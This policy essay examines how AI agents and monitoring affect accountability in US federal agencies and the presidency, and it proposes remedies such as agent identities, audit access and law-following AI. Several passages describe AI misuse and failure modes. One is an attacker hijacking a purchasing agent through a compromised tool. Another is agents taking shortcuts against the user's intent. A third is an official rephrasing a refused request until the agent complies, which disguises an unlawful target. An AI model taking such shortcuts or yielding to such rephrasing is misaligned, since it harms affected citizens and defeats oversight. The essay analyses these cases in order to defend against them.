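The chance that someone reports an unlawful program can depend heavily on how many people know about it. Suppose each person who knows has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them reports it is then 87% if 200 people know, but 5% if only five do. These figures are only illustrative, because real witnesses influence each other and a small team may know more than a large one.

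Logs can replace some witness testimony, and they don't fade as memories do. Investigators can also test a model in a way they can't test people. For example, they can rerun 10,000 old applications with the address changes removed to see which scores fall.

Logs can substitute well for a witness's memory, but they are a poor replacement for the witness's decision to come forward, because an overseer has to know that there is something to look for. Reporters learned of the alleged AI monitoring at the Environmental Protection Agency because employees told them what managers had said in meetings, which no system log would have contained. The agency also controls its own logs, may lawfully delete many of them and can classify others.

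**AI can let agencies act before courts can intervene.** A court can stop an unlawful program before it does most of its damage only if someone learns of it and sues in time. If an AI agent cancels 50,000 people's benefits overnight, a judge can still order the agency to restore them. But O'Keefe and colleagues point out that remedies after the fact are harder to obtain, especially from the federal government, and may be inadequate.

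AI mainly speeds up work that used to require someone to read each file, such as finding a plausible reason to deny each of 50,000 claims. Some actions are already fast without AI. A president dismissed 17 inspectors general with a two-sentence email, and ordinary software can stop payments in bulk. Physical steps would still take time. An AI agent can select people for detention in minutes, but officers have to find and hold them.

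O'Keefe and colleagues argue that people can usually verify that a person is a federal officer, but an AI system could act online without revealing that it works for the government. Their example is an AI system hacking a politician's accounts. The risk is partly old, because intelligence agencies could already hide their part in such an operation. It is newer for ordinary agencies, where a careless choice of login can hide the government's role even when no one intends to deceive.

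### AI agents that borrow an employee's account

Suppose the disability agency's AI agent uses a caseworker's account, and the log shows 600 record changes under her name between two and three in the morning. An investigator can't tell whether she told the agent to make the changes, the agent made them during another task, or an intruder had stolen her password. If the claims bureau and the fraud unit share one account for their AI agents, the log may not even show which office's agent made a change. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*, an opinion piece, describes the same gap and recommends giving every AI agent its own identity.

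Misuse can also look normal when an attacker acts through an AI agent's permissions. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance describes a hypothetical purchasing agent with broad access to an organization's finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and can then alter contracts and approve payments. The log attributes each action to the trusted agent, which delays detection.

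There appears to be no public count of the AI agents working in federal agencies. An inventory entry labeled agentic AI could cover one agent or hundreds, and the inventories omit some uses. For the 2024 inventory, OMB asked whether systems could act without direct human involvement, and more than 60% of the answers were no. OMB has not asked since, so the public can't tell whether that share has fallen.

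Other evidence is suggestive but limited. The Social Security Administration recently asked companies for advice on a strategy that includes AI agents, according to FedScoop. FedScoop's *Why federal agencies need to rethink trusted access* cites a Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency bulletin, which found that 44% of organizations surveyed could see little or nothing of what their AI agents were doing, but those organizations were not necessarily federal agencies. Kovalsky's *The First Federal Guidance on AI Agents Is Here* claims that few agencies can list everything their AI agents can access. That is plausible, but Kovalsky works for Netskope, which sells security products.

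Kovalsky also calls knowing an AI agent's reach a "named federal security requirement," but the May 2026 guidance only makes recommendations. It advises organizations to use AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access. An agency that let an AI agent place holds on disability payments would be ignoring that advice.

NIST is working on more detailed standards. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asked how to limit an AI agent's permissions when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do, and how to connect its actions to a person's authorization. The paper drew more than 600 responses. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), published on October 27, sets out ten principles based partly on those responses. The principles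 would make every AI agent traceable to whoever launched it, keep its access minimal and temporary, and record its actions in a log it can't alter, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*.

The table applies these ideas, along with the "kill switch" that an industry speaker recommended at the October conference, to the disability agency.

| Control | What the agency would do | What an overseer still might not know |
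|---|---|---|
| Separate identity | Log actions under "case agent 12," not a caseworker's name | Whether the person who launched it understood the task |
| Narrow, temporary access | Let it read address files and request documents until 6 p.m., but not change bank details | Whether it requested the right documents |
| Record of delegation | Record that the claims bureau's program manager authorized it, and for what | Whether she had a good reason |
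| Protected log | Store each action where the AI agent cannot edit it | What an outside tool did beyond the agency's own logging |
| Stop switch | Name an official who can suspend it at once | Whether that official is paying attention |

NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle. It plans to demonstrate the principles in practice and publish a guide, but agencies can already take some steps. The international guidance recommends keeping a registry of approved AI agents, periodically comparing it with the agents that are running, and denying access to any unregistered ones. That would also give the agency a current count of its AI agents without waiting for the yearly inventory.

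These controls are important partly because AI agents may find shortcuts that technically achieve an objective but conflict with the user's intention, as the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) warned in August. Giving each agent a separate identity won't prevent that, but it lets an investigator establish which agent acted and which office has to explain why it was running.

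## Who should control comprehensive monitoring

A log that shows which AI agent delayed a payment helps only the people who can read it. Monitoring strengthens upward control if leaders can see what their staff do, and outward accountability if Congress, the courts and the public can see what the leaders do. A government needs both, because leaders can hardly answer for an agency if they can't find out what it is doing. But monitoring that gives leaders more control can also make them harder to hold accountable.

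### How one tool can have both effects

Suppose the department that includes the disability agency buys a program that reads case logs and staff messages and sends its findings to the secretary's office. In its first month, the program finds the analyst's neglected report that the fraud score was wrongly flagging applicants. The secretary reads the report and orders the agency to raise the threshold, so fewer honest applicants have to wait for their money.

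A month later, the secretary's office asks the program to list employees who have criticized the department's fraud crackdown. The program finds the same analyst's draft email to the inspector general, which explains how long the department has known about the wrong flags. The office moves her to another job before she sends it. Her colleagues hear about this and stop putting their doubts in writing. The secretary now knows more about the agency, but the inspector general, Congress and the public will probably learn less.

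The office used the same software in both months, but it asked a different question and used the answer differently. If the inspector general had also received the first report and a record of the second search, the program could have strengthened outward accountability as well.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that AI can strengthen a government's control at the people's expense, but that several parties can also lose control together. For example, if the monitoring program misread the case logs, it would mislead both the secretary and the inspector general.

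### Rozenshtein's argument

Article II of the Constitution vests "the executive power" in a president. Under the unitary executive theory, the president may therefore direct everyone who exercises that power. The Supreme Court moved closer to this view in *Slaughter*, the June 2026 ruling on the Federal Trade Commission. But in an October 2025 lecture, Rozenshtein argued that the main limits on presidents had always been practical, and that AI could remove those limits.

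| Step in the argument | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| One person cannot supervise 400 agencies and nearly three million employees | Past experience |
| AI can read and sort employees' messages in bulk | Present systems |
| A model can infer a president's preferences from speeches, orders and posts | Present systems could attempt it; their accuracy is unproven |
| Officials across the government have to check their decisions against the model | Prediction |
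| The president's preferences then shape decisions the president never hears about | Prediction, dependent on the earlier steps |

Harry Truman predicted that Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, would give orders as president "and nothing will happen." Officials can delay or misread an order, and many never learn what the president wants.

Rozenshtein supports the second step by citing the emails that the administration sent to federal employees in 2025. He said in the lecture that the Department of Government Efficiency had used AI to assess the replies, but public evidence for this is thin. He was more cautious in *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a later conversation with Jack Goldsmith, a law professor who once headed the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. Rozenshtein said there that he was relying on press reports and did not know how far the effort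 had got. His technical point doesn't depend on that episode, since current language models can sort emails by tone or topic.

The third step is the model that Rozenshtein calls "TrumpGPT." It would learn from the president's public record, and the White House would periodically show the president a sample of the model's decisions and correct it. An official working on a wetlands permit or an organic food label could then get a presidential "opinion" on a subject the president had never considered.

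That correction process would cover few decisions. If the president reviewed ten a week, that would be 520 a year, or little more than one for each of the 400 agencies. The president might learn from this sample that the model was usually right, but would learn almost nothing about how well it worked in a particular agency.

A president who used such a model would also need some way to make officials follow it. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, points to a June 2026 executive order that would help. The order implemented Schedule Policy/Career, a category of career jobs whose holders the government can dismiss without the usual procedures and appeals. Monitoring could identify officials in those jobs who resisted the president's policies, and the administration could remove them more easily than before.

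Rozenshtein said in the lecture that he was researching the subject with Nicholas Bednar, a colleague at the University of Minnesota, but they do not appear to have published a joint article. The Law and Technology Workshop (2025) circulated an abstract of a paper by Rozenshtein alone, which he presented that November. In the abstract, he makes the same argument in stronger terms, predicting an executive branch that "thinks with the President's mind."

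### The case for more presidential control

Voters elect the president, not the program manager who kept the vendor's fraud threshold. The Supreme Court relied on this kind of accountability in *Slaughter*, but the power to dismiss officials is of little use to a president who can't find out what they are doing. The Daily Journal's *The unitary executive needs a legislative counterweight* makes the related point that voters cannot review independent agencies' policy judgments in the usual way.

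Bureaucratic friction also protects officials who hide problems. An official can hide a backlog with the same methods that another uses to delay an unlawful order. The disability applicants would have been better off if software had brought the neglected report to the agency head.

Goldsmith asked Rozenshtein why he compared such a system to dictatorship, given that the president is elected and the law might constrain the AI. Rozenshtein conceded that the dispute depends largely on one's view of the unitary executive and of democracy. He suggested that people imagine the same power in the hands of a president they oppose. He also described another view of democracy, in which the president, Congress and the civil service together express the public's will better than the president does alone.

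Elected leaders have a strong claim to know which systems their agencies run, how often those systems fail and who can fix them. They have a much weaker claim to know which employees dislike them, because they don't need that information to run a disability program. Supporters of the unitary executive also have good reason to want accountability to people outside the executive branch, because the theory relies on voters to judge the president. The Heritage Foundation's *Partisans Miss the Point by Debating the Unitary Executive*, a conservative defense of the theory, distinguishes presidential control of the executive branch from presidential lawmaking and looks to Congress for the remedy.

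### Why a model of the president might fail

Goldsmith doubted that anyone could train a model to predict a president's wishes reliably. His example was a September 2025 military strike on a boat near Venezuela. President Trump later said he would not have wanted the second strike. Rozenshtein guessed that Trump would have approved it at the time if he had expected no trouble from it. A model trained on Trump's statements would have had to base its prediction on either what he usually said about drug smugglers or what he would say after the public reacted.

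The model could also be right about the president's existing views and still give bad advice. Goldsmith pointed out that officials from different agencies give each other and the president new facts. A president who wants tougher fraud checks might change that view after learning that the disability agency counts some address changes twice. A model of the president's past opinions would not include that fact unless someone added it. Rozenshtein replied that how much human deliberation the government needs is an empirical question.

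Officials might also ignore the model, as some ignored the 2025 email asking about their previous week's work. A bureau that disliked the model's advice could leave out details when describing its decisions to the model, much as an agency can describe a high-impact AI use so that it sounds minor.

Rozenshtein narrowed his claim in response to Goldsmith. He agreed that the government probably couldn't build an all-encompassing system within three to five years. But he argued that an AI system could increase a president's power without being a perfect deputy, as long as it followed the president's wishes better than existing staff do. He thought even 10% more presidential control would matter. He was willing to describe AI as the next in a series of technologies that includes the telegraph, which let Lincoln direct distant generals.

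The narrower claim is much more convincing, especially for routine decisions about individuals. Rozenshtein gives the example of a model that scores every asylum application. A White House could tune it to reject or accept nearly everyone. To do this, it would need only a threshold, like the one at the disability agency, and the power to change it everywhere at once, not a copy of the president's mind.

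AI could also weaken a president's control. Niu (2026) draws on the history of imperial China to describe "chancellorization," in which a ruler keeps formal authority while the people and systems that handle information acquire the real power. The staff who decide what a president's AI model reads and how it summarizes disagreements could have more influence than most Cabinet members. Niu adds that AI advice can make failures less visible to the public without making them less likely.

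The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* (2026) argues that automation is making the bureaucracy even harder to remove. Dependence on vendors could make this worse. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* cites an estimate that three companies accounted for 88% of business use of language models through APIs. If agencies and the White House relied on the same few models, one fault could mislead all of them.

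### DiNapoli's presidential model

Jason DiNapoli, an Army lawyer, agrees that AI could concentrate power in the presidency but expects it to happen differently. In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model* (2026), he argues that bringing information up to the president would be a larger change than sending a copy of the president's preferences down to every office. His "Presidential Model" would advise the president directly, for example by comparing responses to a military crisis.

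The president would use a central interface, or hub. Separate AI agents would supply it with classified and unclassified information, each covering a department, such as State or Defense, or a task, such as legal analysis or finding flaws in a plan. DiNapoli prefers several AI agents to one because a mistake by the briefing agent might not spread to the others, and because auditors could more easily tell which agent did what. Separation would help less at the hub, where the president could still combine one agent's invented fact with good advice from the others.

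DiNapoli calls this model inevitable because executives and federal employees increasingly use AI, and a president will not want to fall behind them. He cites research by the software company SAP in which 44% of senior executives said they would override a planned decision based on AI insights. The research measures executives' stated willingness to trust AI but doesn't show whether AI improves their decisions. Such trust could make a presidential model dangerous, since a model that tended to agree with its user could reinforce a president's mistakes.

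Few existing AI rules would restrain a president's use of the model. DiNapoli notes that most come from executive orders or agency directives, which a president does not legally have to follow. The Constitution sets firmer limits. The president could not use the model for surveillance that violates the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches. The Justice Department has also long held that a president must personally decide whether to approve a bill. It is less clear when relying on a model's advice would amount to delegating such a decision, or whether AI agents that effectively replaced Cabinet members would need to be "officers" under the Constitution.

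The model's prompts and answers could show whether the president was really making the decisions. DiNapoli expects some of them to fall under the Presidential Records Act, the 1978 law that makes a president's official records public property. He suggests that Congress could make the model's funding conditional on preserving prompts, outputs and logs. A president might still claim executive privilege over deliberations with the model.

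That law has become less secure since he wrote. On April 1, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel declared the act unconstitutional, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Authority to Regulate Presidential Recordkeeping*. The executive branch customarily treats the office's opinions as binding. The White House then issued its own guidance, which covered staff emails and text messages but not all electronic records (Polantz and Sneed, 2026, *Judge halts White House's rollback of presidential records-retention policies*). On its face, that guidance would not have required staff to keep an AI model's logs.

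In May, Judge John Bates found the Presidential Records Act "likely constitutional" and ordered most White House employees to comply with it, according to CBS News' *Judge orders White House staff to comply with presidential records law*. The order doesn't cover the president or vice president, but Law & Crime's *Judge blocks trump admin from completely disregarding Presidential Records Act* reports that records they create themselves were among the three types Bates thought most at risk. Prompts a president typed into the model could therefore be the least protected records, although staff who ran the model would still have to preserve what they handled.

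The government's lawyer told Bates that the White House was keeping the "lion's share" of presidential records. Appeals judges later pressed the administration on what limits, if any, apply to a president's authority over his own documents, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim*.

### Proposals to share or limit the power

Since *Slaughter*, Congress has had more power to regulate how agencies use monitoring tools than to protect the people who oversee them. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general procedures for agencies' work. A law requiring logs or reports would therefore probably be easier to defend in court than one protecting overseers. A president could still veto it, or interpret it narrowly after it passed.

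| Proposal | Who would run it | Law it needs | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic reports to committees | Agencies' systems send them; committee staff read them | A statute that lists the events to report | Agencies redefine the events, or staff stop reading |
| Separate access for auditors | Inspectors general and GAO | A statute that grants continuous, read-only access | Agencies keep important activity out of the logs |
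| AI tools for Congress and courts | Congress's support agencies; the judiciary | Funding, and perhaps new rules for judicial review | The tools see only what agencies supply |
| Protected whistleblower channels | Inspectors general, with a second channel in Congress | A ban on monitoring or tracing the channels | The facts in a report identify its source |
| Limits on monitoring staff | Agencies, with outside auditors checking their searches | A statute that defines permitted purposes | A broad security exception swallows the rule |
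| AI that refuses unlawful orders | Vendors and agencies build it; an independent office tests it | A condition on federal purchases | The executive branch decides what is lawful |

### Reports to Congress and access for auditors

O'Keefe and colleagues propose research into whether the government's AI systems could send real-time updates to congressional committees, alert them to apparent abuses or comply automatically with subpoenas. Some of these ideas are much more difficult than others.

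The simplest version needs no judgment by an AI system. The disability agency's software could notify the committees whenever somebody changed the fraud threshold, turned off logging or doubled the number of payments on hold. An AI system that decided which conduct looked illegal would be much harder to build, and it would produce many false alarms if real abuses were rare. Automatic compliance with subpoenas would prevent the agency from protecting applicants' medical records or claiming executive privilege, so presidents of either party would probably fight it.

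Congress would also have to decide who received the reports. If they went only to committee chairs, the president's party could ignore them whenever it held the majority. Sending them to the senior committee member from each party at the same time would add no expense.

Auditors usually have to ask an agency for its logs, which tells the agency what they are investigating. If they had a continuously updated copy on their own system, they could search it without giving notice. A president can dismiss an inspector general, so GAO should probably have the same access to the logs.

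A second copy of the logs would create another target for hackers. The agency could reduce the harm from a breach by replacing applicants' names with codes. For classified systems, O'Keefe and colleagues raise the possibility of an AI auditor that checks another AI system without revealing sensitive information. It might report only that a system had broken a rule, and a person with a security clearance would then have to investigate.

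### AI tools for Congress and the courts

Caputo is more hopeful than Rozenshtein about AI's effect on accountability. He argues that modern agencies have become too complex for judges and legislators to understand, and that courts have responded by checking procedures more closely than results. This produces delay and paperwork. For example, the Environmental Protection Agency took three years to change one number, its limit on fine particles in the air, and had to process 700,000 comments and write a 200-page explanation.

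AI could help a judge or a committee find the assumptions behind such a decision without making the agency simplify its work. Caputo proposes three legal changes to support this:

- a "Model and System Dossier," which would add each AI system's purpose, tests, monitoring and versions to the official record of a decision
- a rule on when an update changes a system so much that it amounts to amending the rule the system applies, so that the agency must follow a new public process
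- "deference to audit," under which judges would check whether the agency had audited its AI against set standards, instead of deferring to its expertise

At the disability agency, the dossier would show which version of the fraud model scored an application and how the agency had tested that version. If an update would double the number of held payments, the agency might have to announce the change before it took effect. One audit could support thousands of decisions, which should cost less than examining each one from scratch.

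An audit of the whole system could still miss the applicant whose move an AI agent counted twice. The fraud model might pass every test of average accuracy and still give her the wrong score, so a court should not let a good audit settle an individual case. The tools also can't find documents that the agency withholds.

Congress would need its own staff to run such tools. Rozenshtein suggests restoring the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress until it lost its funding in 1995, and expanding AI expertise at the Congressional Research Service. He also proposes technical education and outside experts for the courts. But he warns that legislators and judges may defer to the president even when they fully understand a system.

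### Whistleblowers and limits on monitoring staff

Laws against retaliation help whistleblowers after they report, but monitoring can identify them before they do, as happened to the analyst. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether AI tools could provide an anonymous, untraceable way to contact inspectors general and Congress. Such a channel would have to run outside the agency's network. An AI tool might also remove names and distinctive phrases from a report, though it could remove an important detail by mistake.

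No technical channel can hide a source if only five people know the facts. This is a reason to combine whistleblower protection with automatic reports to Congress, which don't require anyone to take the risk of coming forward.

Limits on monitoring would protect employees who never report anything but want to object to a bad policy within the agency. Rozenshtein thinks the Fourth Amendment permits most surveillance of federal employees' work messages, because employees can expect little privacy in those messages. Congress would therefore have to provide most of the protection.

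A sensible statute would allow agencies to search for stolen files or leaked medical data but forbid them to score employees' political views or loyalty. It could require agencies to give a written reason for each search of a named employee's messages and to record those searches in a log that auditors can read. Leaders would still see how their programs were performing, so they would lose little legitimate control.

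The security exception would be the hardest part to write, because an official could call almost any critic a possible leaker. A president might also argue that Congress cannot restrict how the president supervises subordinates. *Slaughter* did not settle how far Congress can protect ordinary civil servants from presidential control.

### AI systems that refuse unlawful orders

Rozenshtein and O'Keefe both discuss "law-following AI," which would refuse illegal instructions much as commercial chatbots already refuse some dangerous requests. Vendors could train models to refuse such instructions, and agencies could add controls around the models. Congress could make both a condition of federal purchases. Rozenshtein cautions that nobody yet knows how to teach a model what following the law means in general.

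A more limited version is easier to build. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes registering each AI agent in a government department and recording which officer holds the legal power it acts under and how much of that power the officer has delegated. When an agent reached an action that the law reserves to that officer, a separate control would stop the agent and send the decision to the officer. One of the paper's examples is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that used automated calculations to demand money that many welfare recipients did not owe.

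This control would check whether whoever makes a decision has the authority to make it, which is often clearer than whether the decision is lawful. At the disability agency, it could stop the AI agent from ending someone's benefits without an authorized official's approval. But an official could still approve the action for a bad reason, or approve hundreds without reading them.

If AI systems were to refuse more broadly, someone would have to settle disputes over the law, such as the one over presidential records. In April 2026, an AI system that followed the Justice Department's opinion would have treated the Presidential Records Act as void, while one that followed the text of the statute would have refused to delete the records. In May, a judge sided with the statute. A president is unlikely to buy a system that takes Congress's side in such disputes, but one that always accepts the administration's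 reading offers little protection. O'Keefe and colleagues ask more narrowly whether AI systems could comply automatically with court orders, which are usually more specific than statutes.

People can also learn how to get around clear legal checks. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which one government builds an AI review system and a later one, which may be autocratic, inherits it. The system passes or flags each action, and actions can be clearly lawful, clearly unlawful or open to dispute. Consistent rules and good records help catch clearly unlawful actions, but they also let insiders learn which disputed actions will pass. Once the system has deterred the clear violations, standardizing its rules further can increase the danger.

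Suppose an official wants to delay benefits in districts that voted against the president, and the AI agent refuses. The official rewrites the request to target "recent movers in areas with elevated fraud indicators," then keeps adjusting the list of areas until the agent accepts it, so the final record looks like ordinary fraud prevention.

Peterson's model shows how this could happen but not how often it does, and he doesn't argue against audits or clear rules. He wants governments to consider what a successor acting in bad faith could learn from their safeguards. Governments could limit repeated attempts and send every refused request to an auditor outside the agency, who could then compare the original request about voting districts with the version that passed.
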